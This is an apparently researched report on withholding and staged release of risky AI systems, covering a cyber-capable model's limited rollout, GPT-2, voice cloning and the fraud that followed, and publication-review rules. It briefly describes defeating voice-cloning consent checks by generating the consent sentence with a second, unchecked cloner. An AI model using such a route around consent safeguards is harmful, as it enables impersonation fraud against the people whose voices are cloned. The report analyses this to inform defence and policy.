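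Anthropic learned more about the world around the model, chiefly that fixing flaws was slower than finding them. It also learned how to run the safeguards by trying them on less dangerous models. It could learn this only from a live system, because real users send the mix of innocent and harmful requests that a classifier has to tell apart.

In both cases the developer judged its own results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey by researchers at Stanford University, suggested that a neutral board should decide who gets early access to a staged release, partly because auditors may fear losing their access if they publish something unflattering. Partners in Project Glasswing were in that position, and Stenberg, who published the least flattering result, had never received direct access.

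### Who was left out

Four research institutions studied the withheld versions of GPT-2. OpenAI's agreement with each one took a long time to negotiate, and Solaiman and colleagues proposed that developers instead vet researchers once and give them several models on the same terms. Anthropic's October programme works roughly this way.

The choice of partners mattered much more for Mythos Preview, because organisations without access had reason to think they were easier targets. At the launch, these included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the American agency that protects critical systems, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. The National Security Agency, which breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones, was reportedly already using the model. Anthropic never published a full list of partners. Organisations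 spent two months lobbying for a place, Axios reported, and some that got one, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security services in competition with firms that did not.

The selection followed a defensible principle. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people, and one repair by such an organisation protects all its customers. A small company that uses Microsoft's software benefits when Microsoft finds a flaw, even if the company has no access itself. Selecting partners this way does not help organisations with software of their own, and it does little for open-source programs whose maintainers were waiting for an invitation.

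### Whether secrecy served as marketing

Refusing to release a product because it is too powerful is good publicity, and both companies got a great deal of it. The publicity also had downsides, some of them for other people. Press coverage of GPT-2 apparently prompted the talk of misuse that OpenAI then had to monitor, and coverage of Mythos Preview alerted attackers that a language model could now do this work.

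Motive is hard to establish from outside, and a restriction can be both sincere and profitable. It is easier to judge whether the danger was real. The claim about Mythos Preview's exploits has held up. Epoch AI's index, which relied largely on tests designed by other organisations, showed a clear jump. The claim about finding flaws is less secure, and Stenberg has a point there, since most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and from partners using its free credits. GPT-2 posed little danger, as OpenAI's monitoring suggested by November, and the company had admitted from the start that it was unsure.

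The cost of the restriction to its developer is also evidence. Anthropic gave up months of general sales of its best model and says that keeping customers' data for 30 days has cost it business. But a company without enough computers to serve everybody loses less by serving a few, and Anthropic limited subscribers' use of Fable 5 at launch because it expected demand to exceed its capacity. Anthropic probably did lose revenue, but less than the list price suggests.

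### What would show that a delay had worked

A delay works if it reduces the harm from the eventual wide release, or from a rival's, by more than excluded defenders lose by waiting. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the delay. The closest substitute is a comparison between groups, which would need three things that neither company prepared in advance.

Readiness can be measured at the start and end of a staged release. For GPT-2, researchers could have tested how well ordinary readers spotted machine-written news, and counted the websites that had installed some defence, in February and again in November. The Cornell study compared model sizes, so it doesn't show whether readers improved over time.

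The protection from releasing Mythos Preview in stages now has a rough end date. By October, GLM 5.3 could cheaply turn Firefox's fixes into exploits, so attackers had to wait about six months, at least for that task. That is the short end of Anthropic's forecast.

The third is a group of similar organisations that had no access. Suppose attackers broke into 4 in 100 organisations a year in both groups before April. If the rate rises to 5 in 100 among Glasswing partners and 9 in 100 among comparable outsiders now that such models are common, early access has probably prevented about four break-ins per hundred partners a year. If both rates rise to 9, it has prevented none. The estimate would be rough, because Anthropic picked large and well-staffed organisations, which might have coped better anyway. It would also miss the benefit to outsiders who used software that a partner had repaired.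 Mosk's comparison with Chinese firms already uses this design, but it covers the months before attackers had similar models, so the informative period is only beginning.

For now, the repair figures are the best available evidence. Companies that owned their code made good use of the time, Mozilla most visibly. Maintainers of open-source software were still falling behind in November, when the six months were over. In June the security news site CyberScoop cited a joint report in which three security organisations described defenders as "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. So far the delay has mainly given volunteer projects a longer list of known problems.

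A developer could also make its decision easier to judge by saying beforehand what result would stop the next stage. In August 2019, OpenAI said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's findings might change its plan, but it didn't say how much misuse or what findings. If it had committed to withholding the largest version once retrained models could produce convincing propaganda, Middlebury's study would have met that condition, and OpenAI would have had to withhold the model or explain publicly why the condition had been wrong.

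## Voice cloning: systems withheld, systems released, and the fraud that followed

Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview, at least until rivals caught up. No developer of voice cloning has had that much control. Between 2016 and 2025, several companies built similar voice-cloning systems but made different choices about releasing them, so their histories can be compared.

Early voice-cloning systems needed a lot of speech from each person they imitated. Microsoft's VALL-E, described in January 2023, needs only three seconds of speech and no extra training for a new speaker. It works more like a text generator. A separate program turns sound into a sequence of codes, and the model learns from about 60,000 hours of English speech which codes should come next for a given text. When a user supplies a new text and a sample of someone's speech, the model continues the sequence in the same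 voice, and the program turns the codes back into sound.

| System | First shown | Speech needed | What the developer released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe VoCo | November 2016 | About 20 minutes | Demonstration and paper |
| Lyrebird | April 2017 | About 1 minute | Samples, then a public service |
| VALL-E | January 2023 | 3 seconds | Samples and paper |
| Meta Voicebox | June 2023 | 2 seconds | Samples and paper |
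| OpenAI Voice Engine | March 2024 | 15 seconds | Samples, and access for partners |
| VALL-E 2 | June 2024 | 3 seconds | Samples and paper |
| Microsoft VibeVoice | August 2025 | A short clip | Code and weights, partly withdrawn within 11 days |

### Shown but not sold

Adobe presented VoCo at its annual conference, in a session for experimental features. Zeyu Jin, a doctoral student who had worked on it, took a recording of the comedian Keegan-Michael Key and typed new words into the transcript, and the audience heard them in what sounded like Key's voice. Jin said Adobe was looking at safeguards such as watermarks. The team published its method in 2017, but Adobe never sold VoCo. Many prototypes from these sessions never become products, so fear of forgery may not have been the reason.

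Meta said in June 2023 that it would not release Voicebox's model or code because of the risk of misuse. It published the method and a way to recognise Voicebox's output.

Microsoft also withheld VALL-E 2, though it never named the risk as its reason. It did write that a version for real-world use should include a way to confirm that speakers agree to the use of their voices, and a detector for synthetic speech. Smith's *Microsoft Open-Sources VALL-E 2*, a 2026 article labelled as AI-generated, reported that the company had since published the weights. This is almost certainly wrong, because Microsoft's own page still said in July 2026 that it had no plans to expand access. The article also scores the model slightly below human recordings, whereas Microsoft's main claim was that it had scored above them.

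OpenAI withheld more than the others, since it published no detailed method. It built Voice Engine in late 2022 and used it in its products with preset voices. From the summer of 2023 it showed the technology to senior policymakers, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*. BGR, citing TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI had planned to offer cloning to 100 developers on 7 March 2024 and had already set prices. OpenAI postponed the launch and announced a small trial on 29 March.

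The partners in that trial had to get each speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes how doctors at one partner, a Rhode Island hospital group, restored the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour, using the sound from a video made for a school project. Microsoft named this use for VALL-E 2 but did not provide it. The doctors were able to do this because their team had access to the model, without a public release.

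In the same post OpenAI asked banks to stop using voices to identify customers. A commentator for GZERO Media objected that nobody needed a limited trial to understand the risks, because criminals were already sending parents messages in their children's voices.

OpenAI still restricts voice cloning four years after building Voice Engine. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" in December 2025, but only for eligible customers who contact the sales team. An approved organisation can currently create up to 20 voices from recordings, and the speaker must first record a fixed sentence of consent. Any developer, however, can generate a voice that copies no real person from a written description.

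### On sale in the meantime

The startup ElevenLabs opened its voice cloner to the public in January 2023, the same month Microsoft described VALL-E. Within days, users of the message board 4chan were using it to fake recordings of celebrities saying racist and violent things. ElevenLabs responded by limiting cloning to paying customers, at about $5 a month. By the time OpenAI announced its cautious trial, anyone with a bank card had been able to clone a voice for over a year. The Decoder noted in its report on *VALL-E 2* that commercial services needed a longer sample than Microsoft's system, but that matters little if the target has posted a video or given an interview.

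There were free systems too, and several came directly from papers whose developers had kept the model.

| Published method, model withheld | Free version by others | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2018 | Corentin Jemine, a master's student in Belgium, June 2019 | 12 months |
| Microsoft's VALL-E X, March 2023 | A developer using the name Plachtaa, August 2023 | 5 months |
| Microsoft's E2 TTS, June 2024 | The team behind F5-TTS, October 2024 | Under 4 months |

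Some copies were worse than the originals, and Jemine's sounded noticeably artificial. But the gap was shrinking, and a fraudster calling over a bad telephone line doesn't need the best model. James Betker, who released the cloner Tortoise in 2022, argued that if one hobbyist with a computer worth about $15,000 could build it, any motivated company or government could too.

The firms that withheld their systems probably did little to delay access to voice cloning, because people who couldn't rebuild a model from a paper could use ElevenLabs. Adobe may be a partial exception, because nothing comparable to VoCo was on sale in 2016 and Adobe could have added it to audio software that many people already used. Ordinary users might then have had voice editing a few years sooner, though only for voices they had 20 minutes of clean recordings of. OpenAI's restraint may also have kept cloning out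 of ChatGPT, where very many people would have come across it without looking for it.

### Eleven days of VibeVoice

Microsoft's researchers, by contrast, released the code and weights of VibeVoice, a model for producing long conversations such as podcasts, on 25 August 2025. The MIT licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them. The model card, which survives on a copy of the larger version, limits the model to research. It rules out cloning a real person's voice without recorded consent, such as for ransom or to get past voice checks. It also describes safeguards: a spoken disclaimer in every audio file, an inaudible watermark, and logs of requests to detect abuse.

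Few of these safeguards constrain someone who runs the model on their own computer. A user can cut a spoken disclaimer out of an audio file, and Microsoft can log only the requests sent to its own servers.

On 5 September Microsoft announced that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It has not said what they did. It first said it had disabled the project page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". That condition could not be met, because other people had the files. In its current notice, in *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft drops the condition and says only that it has removed the speech-generation code.

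A group of users had already made a backup on 4 September, after noticing that the original had gone. According to the backup's page (vibevoice-community, 2025), the copy keeps the voice cloning and adds training code that Microsoft never published, which users can use to adapt the model to a particular voice. The project is therefore easier to misuse than it was when Microsoft withdrew it, and the licence allows both the copy and the added code.

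Microsoft took down the larger model, which other accounts now host, but its *VibeVoice-1.5B* page still offered the smaller model's weights in August 2026. A month earlier, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* listing showed about 35,000 recent downloads of the smaller model. Anyone who downloads those weights can get the missing code from the backup.

Even a complete withdrawal would have failed, because any one person who had downloaded the weights could put them back online. If 1,000 people had downloaded them, and each had a 1 in 200 chance of ever doing so, the chance that nobody did would be 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Unlike Anthropic after the Mythos Preview leak, Microsoft had no access to cut off.

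Withdrawal may still deter a few casual users, and it shows that the developer no longer approves of the use. Microsoft then took a more effective step in December 2025, when it released a smaller real-time model with ready-made voices and left out the component that turns a recording into a new voice. Someone could train a replacement, but that takes more skill than running a program. By July 2026 people were downloading this version about 18 times as often as the older one. The comparison is rough because the smaller model is also newer and needs less computing power, but evidently many users of a speech model don't need it to clone voices.

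### Two famous calls

The first widely reported case of suspected voice-cloning fraud took place in March 2019. The head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary after a call from a man who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the case that August, based on an account from the company's insurer, Euler Hermes. Most of the evidence that a machine was involved is that the victim recognised the chief executive's slight accent and the melody of his voice. Investigators found no suspects, and the caller may have been a good human mimic.

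The second case is much better documented. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician named Paul Carpenter $150 to make the recording. Carpenter told NBC News that he made it with ElevenLabs in less than 20 minutes for $1. The security firm Pindrop linked the audio to ElevenLabs within days, and ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible, which it could not have done if Carpenter had used a free model on his own computer.

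Kramer said afterwards that he had wanted to warn the country about AI. If so, the calls were a capability demonstration on unwitting voters. On 8 February, 18 days after the calls, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law, which makes robocalls using one illegal without the recipient's prior consent. The FCC had opened an inquiry into the subject in November 2023, so the calls hurried a decision it was already considering. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* mentions the ruling as background to OpenAI's trial. The FCC later fined Kramer $6 million, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025.

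The ruling works against political consultants and telephone companies, which regulators can find and penalize, but it does little to stop a swindler abroad who is already committing fraud. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took a different approach and offered prizes for ways to detect cloned voices or prevent their misuse. It announced the winners in April 2024, but none has become a standard protection on ordinary telephones.

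### What the loss figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, contains the bureau's first national count of losses to crimes involving AI. It lists 22,364 complaints from 2025 that mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893 million. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) puts losses to all online crime at nearly $21 billion, so the AI share is about 4%. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI complaints and reported 39% of the losses, an average of about $112,000 each.

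Very little of this money is known to have gone to cloned voices.

| Losses in 2025 | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, all complaints mentioning AI | $893 million | Text, images, video and voice |
| FBI, investment scams mentioning AI | $632 million | Mostly automated chats, fake endorsements and fake videos |
| FBI, business payment fraud involving AI | $30 million | Forged emails as well as voices |
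| FBI, family "distress" scams | Over $5 million | Calls from a supposed relative in trouble |
| FTC, all impostor scams | $3.5 billion | Impostors of every kind, with or without AI |

Distress scams come closest to the crime people usually have in mind, and they make up less than 1% of the FBI's AI total. That figure may include calls made without a cloned voice, since scammers were phoning grandparents and posing as crying grandchildren long before 2023, and a crying voice on a poor line is easy to mistake for a grandchild's.

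Other gaps make the figures too low. Complainants can mention AI only if they suspect it, and the FBI says many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. Many other victims never complain. *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) describes two surveys in which few victims had reported the scam to the federal government or the local police, often because they didn't expect to get their money back.

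Attempts to correct for this vary widely. Gallup estimates that all scams in 2025 totaled $68 billion (Malek Ash, 2026, *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*). The Consumer Federation of America puts online scams and crimes at $148 billion and AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026). Both of these figures are about seven times what the FBI counted. The AI estimate therefore seems to rest on the assumption that victims report AI fraud as often as other fraud, and it does not account for victims who complained without knowing that AI was involved.

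If victims had reported only one dollar in a hundred lost to distress scams, the true loss would be about $500 million, which is serious but still small compared with what impostors take by other means. Losses to companies can be much larger per case. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with forged versions of colleagues' faces and voices. That was five times the losses the FBI recorded for distress scams in a year.

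Official figures also cannot yet show whether voice fraud jumped after ElevenLabs opened in 2023 or after VibeVoice was released. The FBI did not track AI in complaints before 2025, and *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) still used the 2025 count in December 2026.

### Listening for a fake

Most people can't reliably tell synthetic speech from real speech. In *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes* (2023), Kimberly Mai and colleagues at University College London played both kinds to 529 people, who caught 73% of the fakes. That study predates the current generation of voice-cloning tools. In a 2025 study, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people. Listeners who heard a real voice and its clone thought they were the same person about 80% of the time,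 and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

In another 2025 study, Nadine Lavan of Queen Mary University of London and colleagues found that listeners judged 58% of cloned voices and 62% of real voices to be human. At those rates, someone who received 1,000 calls apparently from relatives, one of them fake, would hang up on about 380 real relatives and have a 58% chance of believing the impostor.

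These experiments used strangers' voices, and people know their own families' voices better. But the listeners were calm and knew that some of the voices were fake.

Vendors are a more promising place to stop fraud, since they see who is asking for a clone. In March 2025 Consumer Reports tested six companies that sell voice cloning. Four of them, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, let the tester clone a voice from publicly available audio with little more than a ticked box confirming the right to use it. Descript and Resemble AI required more, but the tester found ways around their checks.

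Even the better consent checks can be defeated with a second voice cloner. OpenAI, for example, asks the speaker to read out a sentence of consent and compares that recording with the sample. An attacker can produce the sentence in the victim's voice using free models such as VibeVoice, which do not check for consent. OpenAI's other protection, selling only to organisations it has approved, does not have this weakness.

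### Lyrebird's argument

Lyrebird's founders, three doctoral students at the University of Montreal, expected much of this in 2017. They launched the company with imitations of the voices of Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, and said on an ethics page that they meant to offer the technology to everyone. They argued that courts and the public treat recordings as strong evidence, and that voice cloning would make this trust dangerous no matter who developed it first. If everyone could use the technology, they reasoned, people would soon learn that recordings can be faked, and forgeries would no longer fool them. They compared voice cloning with Photoshop, which had taught people to doubt photographs.

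This is an unusual warning argument because it calls for releasing the artifact. Lyrebird's founders did not really carry it out. Their public service asked users to read a series of set sentences aloud, so people mostly cloned their own voices. Descript bought the company in 2019 and kept a consent requirement. ElevenLabs carried out the full experiment, though not as a public lesson.

Awareness grew, but too slowly to support the argument. In September 2024, more than seven years after Lyrebird's launch and 20 months after ElevenLabs opened, the British bank Starling surveyed about 3,000 adults and found that 46% did not know voice-cloning scams existed. Over the same period, the tools improved from passable to nearly perfect. Anyone unaware of the scams was a possible victim, and older people, who lose the most per complaint, are probably among the last to learn of them.

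Knowing about cloning also does little to help people hear it. Mai and colleagues gave some listeners examples of synthetic speech beforehand, and their detection improved only slightly. Checking the caller's identity in another way is more useful. In July 2024 an executive at Ferrari received a call about a confidential deal in the voice of the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive became suspicious and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Starling's advice to agree on a secret phrase with relatives works the same way. People can take either precaution without access to a cloner. They only need to believe that one exists, which they could have learned from Adobe's stage demonstration or a news report.

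Financial institutions were slow to act even when they knew the risk. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice to get into his Lloyds Bank account, and described how in *Vice*. OpenAI publicly appealed to banks a year later. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at the Federal Reserve that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint for moving large sums, which he called crazy. Banks can change this themselves, as websites could after Firesheep, and they have had good evidence of the problem since 2023.

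The founders also seem not to have considered what would happen if they succeeded. If people distrust all recordings, a politician caught on tape can call the tape a fake. In 2023 Palanivel Thiagarajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, dismissed two leaked clips as machine-made. The news site Rest of World had experts examine the clips, and they judged the second to be authentic, but a public that had fully accepted Lyrebird's message would have had no reason to believe them.

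## Who decides, and by what rule

Each company that built a voice cloner decided for itself whether to release it, and in practice the least cautious one decided for everybody. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that this can happen even when everyone involved wants to do good. The problem, which they call the unilateralist's curse, arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects all the others.

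### One publisher is enough

Suppose ten groups have the same result, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group judges carefully and independently but has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With thirty groups it is about 79%.

Bostrom and colleagues treat each group's judgement as the true value of publishing plus a random error. A group publishes if its estimate is above zero, so the groups that publish are those with the most optimistic errors. Similarly, the bidder who most overestimates an item at auction tends to win it and overpay. If the true value is one unit below zero and errors are typically about one unit, a single group publishes wrongly 16% of the time, and at least one of four groups does so about half the time.

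These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently, but researchers in one field read the same papers and tend to overlook the same dangers. If all ten groups always erred together, the chance of a wrongful publication would be only 5%, so the true figure is probably between 5% and 40%. But shared mistakes also make consulting the other groups less useful.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the groups first share their data and reasoning. This often fails for dangerous results, because the groups may not know of each other, and telling them may itself be the disclosure in dispute. A group that can't consult the others can ask what it should believe if it were the only one in favour, because its decision makes a difference only in that case. In one of their examples, a group deciding alone should go ahead if its evidence is favourable at all. With two groups, each should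 go ahead only if its evidence is at least 0.54 units above zero, and with four, at least one unit. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can usually do this calculation. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a forum post, makes a related argument against the view that the curse affects every kind of decision-maker.

Their other remedy is to follow a rule regardless of one's own judgment. The rule could be an existing law or custom, a majority vote, or a guess at how a vote would go. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would work, because then only one person's errors count. A majority vote does better. If ten groups each have an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that six or more are wrong is about three in a million.

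A still more cautious rule would let any group block publication. If publishing would do good, and each of ten groups independently has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it too dangerous, at least one will block it about 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and give the vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

The two errors are not equally bad, however. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a group can later publish what it withheld but cannot take back what it published. This is a good reason to let doubters delay a paper, but a poor reason to let them block it permanently. Delay can also do lasting harm if the paper warns of something attackers are already using.

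Some historical cases also count against conformity. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, relies on that concession. They reply that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may once have offset the curse. Their reply is convincing for capability demonstrations, because science now rewards whoever comes first, and a researcher gets attention for showing something alarming but very little for withholding it.

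To lift the curse, a decider has to cover everyone who could publish the result. None of the existing ones does.

| Decider | When it acts | The most it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Authors and laboratories | From the first idea | Drop the project or keep it secret |
| Conferences and journals | Once the paper exists | Refuse the paper |
| US biosecurity advisory board | When somebody refers a paper | Advise against publication |
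| Research funders | Before the experiment | Refuse or withdraw money |
| Governments | At any time | Order a halt, where a law allows it |

### Authors and laboratories

Laboratories know the most about their own results and can act earliest. In March 2019, shortly after OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it hosted a dinner with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups. The guests played the review panel of an imaginary company and debated whether to publish breakthroughs such as a generator of realistic video. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that many guests thought it easier to prevent misuse while designing a project than after finishing it.

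Twenty researchers answered a short survey. One group thought openness was the best norm in almost all cases, another favoured review before publication, and the third favoured sharing within trusted circles. They agreed that if the field restricted publication at all, everyone should follow the same rules, which is roughly what the theory of the unilateralist's curse recommends. The sample was small and, as Leibowicz and colleagues say, unscientific.

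Laboratories have mostly written their own rules. Wasil and colleagues describe practices in 2023, when a committee at DeepMind met every two weeks to discuss projects and papers, and another laboratory sorted its information into secret, private and public. OpenAI published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, citing both competition and safety, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted. According to the Partnership on AI, one way publication rules can go wrong is that a company protects its intellectual property and describes this as acting responsibly.

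Wasil and colleagues propose that each laboratory set up a risk review board with at least one member each from its technical safety, governance and security teams. The board would skim abstracts, exempt most papers and advise management whether to publish the rest in full, in part or not at all. At the publication rates of the time, they expected three to ten full reviews per laboratory. Researchers would also fill in a questionnaire about possible misuse, competitive pressure, the benefits of publishing and alternatives to full disclosure.

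Such a board could improve a laboratory's judgement, but it covers only that laboratory. If boards cut the chance of a wrong decision from 5% to 2.5% at all ten groups, the chance that at least one publishes would fall from 40% to 22%. If only five groups had boards, it would fall to 32%. Wasil and colleagues also acknowledge that board members, as employees, might fear retaliation for opposing a paper their managers like.

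The questionnaire gives researchers a place to name benefits, but leaving it blank has no fixed consequence. The board would then have only risks to consider, unless a member thought of a benefit the researchers had missed.

Their third proposal, responsive release, deals with the credit that researchers lose by staying silent. A team writes up its finding, timestamps it and stores it privately with a note on why it is not publishing. It publishes when another team reports something similar, or it may do so after a set time. Robert Hooke did much the same in the seventeenth century when he first announced his law of springs as an anagram, though a hash commitment now serves the purpose better.

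The scheme has a weakness that follows from the curse. If ten teams hold a result and one publishes rashly, the other nine release theirs too, some perhaps with better methods. It would be safer for those nine to use the timestamp to prove they had the result and keep the details private. Nobody gets a warning while the finding is in storage, either, so the scheme suits results with little warning benefit.

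### What authors wrote when a conference asked

Conferences can apply one rule to thousands of papers from competing laboratories. In 2020 NeurIPS became the first major machine-learning conference to require a statement of each paper's broader impact, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collects the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers.

| | Theory papers | Application papers | All papers |
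|---|---|---|---|
| Effectively declined to write one | 25% | 2% | 10% |
| Average length in words | 117 | 203 | 169 |

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and discussed misuse in detail. The shortest were two words, "Not applicable." Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

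Authors wrote about both benefits and harms, but more about benefits. Words meaning "positive" appeared in 90% of the statements and words meaning "negative" in 80%. Ashurst and colleagues say that counting words is a crude method, because an author may mention a use in healthcare as a benefit without using any such word. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a sample of the statements instead. They found that some authors left out harms or said there were none, and that bias, privacy and reliability came up most often. Few of the generative-audio papers that Barnett read named a harm, so asking all authors for a statement probably makes them mention more harms.

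It is much less clear that the statements changed what anyone released. Authors wrote them after finishing the research, and the conference set no standard for their quality. Ashurst and colleagues conclude that the process in many ways encouraged authors to do the minimum. The proceedings include 185 papers whose authors declined to give a statement, so the lack of a stated benefit did not prevent their acceptance.

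In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that asked about negative effects. Other venues copied it. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main language-processing conferences, bases its checklist largely on the NeurIPS one and expects authors to discuss positive or negative effects on society.

In the same year, Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations. Researchers should report more about their work and routinely discuss its consequences. Research managers should review risks earlier and praise people who point them out. Conferences should make consequences part of peer review and create a separate process for risky papers. The Partnership on AI also wrote that research need not have a socially beneficial use to be worthwhile, but that researchers whose work is clearly risky should name its legitimate uses,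 such as face-swapping for film effects, so that others can weigh them against the risks.

This is sensible, but it gives authors an incentive to find a use for anything, and the long lists of uses in voice-cloning papers show how easy that is. A discussion of harms can also give attackers ideas. The Partnership on AI has raised the possibility that authors could send that discussion to reviewers without publishing it.

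### What conferences can refuse

NeurIPS kept the checklist for 2026. According to the main-track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), authors need not include a section on broader impacts but should consider negative impacts. Reviewers can flag a paper for a second review by ethics specialists, who advise but cannot reject. In extreme cases, the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, however good the science. According to the call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), such rejections are rare, and the authors received guidance and an invitation to resubmit.

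A paper that names no benefit breaks none of these rules. Its purpose matters more, since NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. A stated use could help a borderline paper by suggesting a different goal. If a paper exposes a security flaw, the conference expects its authors to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures.

The same code calls for safeguards when researchers release models with a high risk of misuse, and for enough information in every paper to reproduce the results. Authors who redact a dangerous method would satisfy the first request but might fail the second. The Partnership on AI described this kind of conflict, in which a team withholds its training data out of caution and a conference rejects the paper for it.

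NeurIPS also accepts papers that the authors have already posted online. Rejecting such a paper after an ethics review denies the authors a publication but cannot keep its contents secret.

Two researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, patches that looked helpful but would have introduced flaws, to show that such patches could pass review. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted their paper for 2021. That April a leading maintainer barred the university from contributing to Linux, and the researchers withdrew the paper within days. The conference's committee admitted that its review had fallen short and promised an ethics review for later submissions.

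The complaint was mostly about the researchers' method, since the maintainers had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Withdrawing the paper did not undo the demonstration, which had been online for weeks. USENIX Security, another leading conference, has since required every author to discuss ethics, including the decision to publish. It also expects authors to share their code and data or justify withholding them.

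Nobody at these conferences expects an exploit to be useful in itself. Reviewers accept that publishing one has value as a warning, and they want to know whether the researchers told the software's maker. This is easier to check than a claim about future benefits, but it assumes there is a maker to tell. The Partnership on AI notes that with realistic fake video the weakness is in human vision, and that it is unclear whom researchers should notify.

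### Journals, one after another

After two worrying papers in the early 2000s, one of them on mousepox, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen manuscripts for information that was especially easy to misuse. The journals had no legal duty to comply. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the agreement may have helped lift the unilateralist's curse, the risk that one journal's misjudgment is enough to get harmful work published. Such screening works only if nearly every journal takes part and reaches similar conclusions.

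Journals can reach different decisions about the same paper. David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta in Canada rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA they had ordered by mail. Many experts feared that the method would help someone rebuild smallpox itself. *Science* and *Nature Communications* rejected the paper, and *Science* told the team that the paper's scientific value did not justify the administrative burden of handling dual-use research. *PLOS ONE* sent it to a committee on dual-use research, which concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the journal published it in January 2018.

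Authors can keep submitting a paper until a journal accepts it, so the most permissive journal decides. The stated benefit mattered in this case because the committee could weigh the team's aim of developing a safer smallpox vaccine against the danger. Critics replied that safer vaccines already existed. A paper with the same method and no stated use would have been harder to defend, though equally useful to an attacker.

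### Advisers and funders in biology

The US biosecurity board, the NSABB, has up to 25 members, with expertise ranging from microbiology to national defence. It can ask authors to remove details, as it did with the bird flu papers, but cannot force them to. When the board approved the 1918 virus paper in 2005, Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote that the paper would have appeared even if the board had objected. Wasil and colleagues add that American rules requiring a review of risky research apply only to projects funded by certain agencies.

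The board weighs benefits against risks, so a result with no use would start at a disadvantage. But its members judge for themselves what a result is good for. In the bird flu votes, they argued about whether laboratories monitoring the virus could use the mutations, regardless of what the authors had written.

Funders act earlier than the board and have more power over the researchers they pay. In 2024 the US government issued a policy requiring researchers to weigh the risks and benefits of certain experiments on dangerous microbes and agree on a plan to reduce the risks, which could cover how they would communicate the results. President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, a day before that policy was due to take effect. The order halted funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a microbe more harmful, for example by helping it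 spread, and called for a new policy within 120 days.

The new policy took more than a year. The White House approved it on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the government planned to put the policy into practice in mid-November.

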